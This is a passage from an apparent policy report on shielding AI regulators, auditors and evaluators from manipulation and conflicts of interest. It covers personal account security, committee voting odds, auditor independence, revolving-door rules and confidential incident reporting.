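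These account protections don't address recruitment or threats. In Britain, NPSA's *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* (2024) offers guidance for people who face espionage, coercion or physical harm, and for their families.

### What to do first

An overseer with little technical help could work through these steps in order. The first two take priority because an attacker who breaks into an email account can use its contents in many other attacks.

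1. Buy two security keys and add both to the main work and personal email accounts. Turn off sign-in by text message or one-time code wherever possible, and turn on Advanced Protection for a personal Google account.
2. Delete app passwords, unknown passkeys and email forwarding rules, then sign out of every session.
3. Call back on a known number before acting on any request for a file, a password or a change to a document.
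4. Turn on automatic updates, replace any phone that no longer gets them, and consider Lockdown Mode on Apple devices.
5. Set a PIN with the mobile phone company, so that a caller can't easily take over the number, and use an end-to-end encrypted app for sensitive messages.
6. Write the number of an IT team or helpline on paper, and call it after any mistake, even an embarrassing one.
7. Leave phones outside for the few conversations that would do real damage if someone recorded them.

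## Protecting decisions when one person has been manipulated

Security keys and call-backs stop many attacks, but over several years somebody in almost any office will trust the wrong person. An institution can limit the damage by making sure one person's mistake isn't enough to decide the outcome. Nuclear forces, courts and bank supervisors have worked on this problem for decades.

### How much protection a committee gives

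Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member has a 10% chance of falling under an attacker's influence, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least three members. The chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and the chance of getting four or five is another 0.05%. The total is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person made the decision alone.

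The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, and everyone else opposes the attacker | Three of the five members | 0.9% |
| Majority vote, but two members already honestly agree with the attacker | One of the other three | 27% |
| Majority vote, but all five rely on one briefing that the attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting | The briefing, or three members | 11% |
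| All five must agree, and the attacker wants to block the decision | Any one member | 41% |

A divided committee can be easier to steer than a single official, and hard decisions about AI are likely to divide committees. If the members all rely on the same briefing, having several people decide no longer protects the decision. Requiring unanimity makes it very hard to push through a bad decision but easy to block a good one, so an institution should consider which mistake would be worse. For example, it could require two signatures to declare a potentially dangerous model safe, but let any one qualified person order another test.

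American nuclear forces use a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each person must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A small AI office would fail that requirement if a deputy signed whatever its only engineer recommended.

No insider is publicly known to have launched an American nuclear weapon without authority. That is weak evidence that the two-person rule works, because the weapons also have locks and guards, and very few insiders would try. There is better evidence of how shared checks fail. In August 2007, airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people in turn had skipped required checks, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

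### Independent evidence

The EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to vote for such a warning, and a third to support a request for information from a company. With all 60 places filled, an attacker would need 31 votes to push through a false warning.

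But when a company supplies information at the panel's request, only the member leading the task and the contributors, usually two, may see it. The other members have to rely on their account, so misleading one or two people might be enough to mislead the panel. The restriction protects trade secrets and gives a spy fewer people to target, which are good reasons to keep it. The panel could reduce the risk by having each person who saw the information write down a conclusion before reading the others'.

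A 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues supports this. They asked students factual questions and let some see other people's estimates before revising their own. These students' estimates became more alike but no more accurate as a group. The questions were far simpler than whether an AI model is safe, but experts who read each other's drafts before writing their own could easily converge in the same way.

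Two organisations may also be less independent of each other than they look. METR receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute, partners with it, and has a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. No public evidence suggests that these ties have changed a finding. Still, an official who hears the same conclusion from METR and the institute should check whether they ran separate tests or relied on the same data from the developer.

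Illinois's audits have a similar weakness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer may also forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying material. These limits make theft harder, but they also leave the state with little evidence for checking whether someone fooled the auditor.

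### Written reasons, dissent and delay

Written reasons help if they identify the evidence a decision depends on. A colleague can then see that a finding relies on one unverified email and check the email. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they are told in advance that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Officials should therefore be told in advance that an outside reviewer will read their reasons, and not only a boss whose preferences are obvious.

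Members who disagree should be able to record their dissent. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but if one other person gave the right answer, their errors fell by roughly three quarters. One honest dissenter could similarly make it easier for others to resist a manipulated majority. Publishing dissents before the final vote would tell an attacker whom to target, so it is safer to keep them internal until then.

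Waiting periods are most useful for unusual decisions, such as exempting one company from a rule or reversing a finding overnight. A delay of a few days gives colleagues time to contact the supposed source of a document. Longer delays may also weaken the effect of persuasion, most of which had faded after a month in Hackenburg's chatbot experiments.

EU procedure already includes one such delay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner and even keep a model off the market. It needs this power, but attackers often invent emergencies, so an emergency order would be safer if it expired unless officials who had no part in the original decision confirmed it.

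The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a closed case if its decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This safeguard is valuable because people often discover manipulation long after it has worked.

Contact logs are mainly useful for repairing the damage after someone has been manipulated, because they help an institution find out which decisions to reopen. For each substantive conversation, a log can record who took part, the date, how it took place and what the other person wanted. If an official learns that the "Lynne Parker" who contacted them was an impostor, the log can show which colleagues also heard from the impostor and what they were working on. There is little direct evidence that logs prevent manipulation, and people may leave out contacts that embarrass them.

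### Gifts, shares and later jobs

EU AI Office staff are subject to the Commission's ordinary rules. According to the European Commission's *Staff and ethics*, they need permission to accept gifts worth more than €50 and to take a new job within two years of leaving. The Commission may forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with its interests. Senior officials generally may not lobby their old institution for 12 months on matters they were responsible for.

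Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020) reports that the Commission rejected 0.62% of officials' requests for permission in 2019. The campaign group gives this as evidence that the rules are too weak, but the figure doesn't count requests approved with conditions, or people who never applied because they expected a refusal. It also predates the AI Office. A better test would be whether officials regularly join companies they have just investigated.

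Rules on shares are easier to check. When Ian Hogarth became the first chair of what is now the UK AI Security Institute in June 2023, he owned stakes in several AI companies, including Anthropic. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that he sold his Anthropic shares at a price calculated as of the day he took the job. He therefore could not profit from any later rise in their value, including any rise his own decisions caused. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

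Recusal, or staying out of certain decisions, is a weaker protection because someone has to recognise each conflict as it arises. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a British research funding agency, announced he was joining Anthropic. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, but it funds a good deal of AI research. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, said officials had already agreed that Clifford could remain chair if he recused himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

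A parliamentary committee chair called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned two days later. The government kept him on until 6 November for an orderly handover, but banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime. The ban was better than recusal alone because outsiders could easily see if someone broke it.

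The EU is having a similar argument about its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe. In June the Commission said he would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, during his term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Campaigners objected to his other positions, including at Siemens, and one said he owned AI shares worth millions of euros. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026). Suspending a board role temporarily removes a duty to the company, but it doesn't change the value of any shares or of a job waiting afterwards.

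In the United States, a bank's senior examiner must wait a year after leaving the supervisory agency before working for that bank. The evidence for such bans is limited. The studies of financial lawyers and patent examiners found that the prospect of an industry job can make officials tougher or more lenient, so a long ban could remove a reason to be tough as well as a temptation to be lenient.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

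Under Illinois's ban on financial ties, the developer still chooses its own auditor every year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

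The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier to repeat than judging whether an AI company followed its safety policy. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than any available for Illinois's approach, and the state could copy the random assignment fairly cheaply once there are enough qualified auditors.

American accounting law also has two kinds of rule that the Illinois audit provisions lack. Since 2002, the lead partner on a listed company's audit has had to step aside after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief within a year, the audit firm generally has to give up the client.

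There may also be few auditors to choose from. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Illinois law provides no licence, register or disciplinary board for AI auditors. They run a company that could benefit from new standards, and they overstate the law when they write that it forbids research relationships between auditors and developers, since it forbids only financial interests. But they are right that nobody could strike off an auditor for poor work.

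Illinois is nevertheless ahead of the other states on independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from AI companies. METR refuses it, along with donations from employees of the leading companies, although it uses a lot of free model access. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, generally charges the companies it works for a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the price never depends on the result and that staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. METR's approach removes a direct incentive to please companies, but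 Apollo's may be easier for a growing industry to sustain. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, notes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund for assessments. That would resemble the Gujarat system if someone independent ran the fund and assigned the evaluators. If the companies controlled the fund, evaluators would have to please several of them instead of one.

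| Overseers | Rules on money and jobs | Rules on information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office staff | Permission for larger gifts and for new jobs within two years | Professional secrecy, even after leaving | The Commission has rarely refused a job request |
| Outside experts who test models for the EU | Declaration of interests; the Commission considers contracts with AI companies over at least the past year | Security check before appointment | A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify them |
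| Illinois auditors | No financial interest in the developer; fee can't depend on the result | The developer may restrict notes and copying | The developer chooses the auditor |
| METR | No payment from AI companies | Six levels of confidentiality, code names for unreleased models | Relies on companies for access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its department's conflict and later-employment rules | The first chair agreed not to share non-public information with outside interests | Companies can refuse to submit a model |

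The EU's rules for outside experts also limit a company's influence over its evaluators. A company may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert over that objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal which tests the experts run. METR's staff inside Anthropic, who work on company equipment, have no comparable legal protection.

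### Nobody has to report an attack on an overseer

Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition covers harm from models, loss of control and similar events. Someone could steal an auditor's notes or threaten a regulator without triggering this requirement. EU institutions must report significant cyberattacks to their shared security team, CERT-EU, but they probably would not have to report a fake committee invitation, even if an official replied to it with an opinion.

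METR has one of the more detailed published policies on preventing leaks. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes live practice interviews in which new staff learn to handle sensitive questions. METR warns them that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal something, because a caller can work through a list of companies and notice which one they won't discuss. METR also keeps an internal log of mistakes and near misses, which other evaluators could learn from if METR shared it.

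A confidential reporting system for all overseers would be more useful. If ten organisations each received one odd invitation, each might ignore it, but someone who saw all ten could recognise a campaign and warn the others. American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the reports have helped identify hazards, though it is hard to measure how many accidents they prevented. A system for AI overseers should also accept reports about developers, so neither developers nor the agencies that employ the overseers should run it.

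Intelligence agencies already warn some officials about specific threats. Around 2015 the FBI told Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, that a woman who had raised money for his campaign was a suspected Chinese agent. He then cut off contact, as Axios reported in 2020. In November 2025 Britain's MI5 told members of Parliament that two supposed recruiters on LinkedIn worked for Chinese intelligence. Swalwell's case suggests that a specific warning can end a relationship, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this works. An evaluator at a small non-profit may never get such a warning, because nobody has the job of giving it.

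Small organisations also need money for lawyers and security. Under international standards for bank supervision, the law should protect supervisors from lawsuits over good-faith work and from the cost of defending themselves. Independent AI evaluators have no equivalent protection. The Midas Project couldn't buy insurance after its dispute with OpenAI. A shared fund could keep a lawyer and a security specialist available to a dozen small groups, none of which could afford both alone. The fund should commit to paying for a group's defence regardless of what the group has published, so that the money doesn't become another way to influence these groups.

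Judges get physical protection as well. After a gunman killed the son of federal judge Esther Salas at her New Jersey home in 2020, Congress passed a law that lets federal judges have their home addresses removed from commercial databases. Such attacks are so rare that it is hard to measure whether the law prevents them, but removing addresses costs little and would suit AI regulators and auditors equally well.

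### The costs of protection

Second reviews and waiting periods take time that small offices don't have. In June 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If two of them had to read every document, they would get through fewer. An attacker who wanted to cause delay could also trigger these checks with repeated false alarms. It makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for decisions that are unusual or hard to reverse, and to let one person handle routine letters.

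Strict rules on contact can leave overseers ignorant of the technology and, where testing is voluntary, lead companies to refuse them access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026. This shows how little an evaluator can do when a company refuses, though it isn't evidence that the institute's conflict rules caused the refusal. Recording meetings is usually better than banning them, because officials still learn what the company knows.

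Secrecy protects overseers but also hides their failures. The EU publishes the names, CVs and declared interests of its scientific panel, which helps journalists find conflicts of interest but also gives a group like TA419 a list of targets. Publication is the better choice, because a capable spy could probably identify most of the experts anyway, while the public could not. Home addresses and the names of people working on a live case should stay private, because they help an attacker far more than they help the public. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests, which is reasonable for trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to discover that someone misled an auditor.

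People can use warnings about manipulation to dismiss critics. In August 2020 the FBI briefed Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Johnson, who were investigating Joe Biden's family, about possible foreign disinformation. The senators later complained that the briefing had contained nothing specific and that leaks about it had made their inquiry look like Russian propaganda. An AI company could similarly dismiss a damaging test result by pointing out that a foreign network had shared it.

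Overseers can reduce this risk by judging a claim separately from its source. If a spy sends a regulator a genuine test result showing that a model is dangerous, the model is just as dangerous as if a professor had sent the result. The regulator should investigate the spy, but also repeat the test.

When an institution discovers that someone manipulated one of its members, it should review the affected decision without that member and without any evidence that only they supplied. It should keep the decision if the remaining evidence supports it. If it automatically reversed every decision that an attacker had tried to influence, a company facing a fine could secretly arrange for someone to offer an official a bribe to support the fine, then expose the bribe to get the fine reversed.
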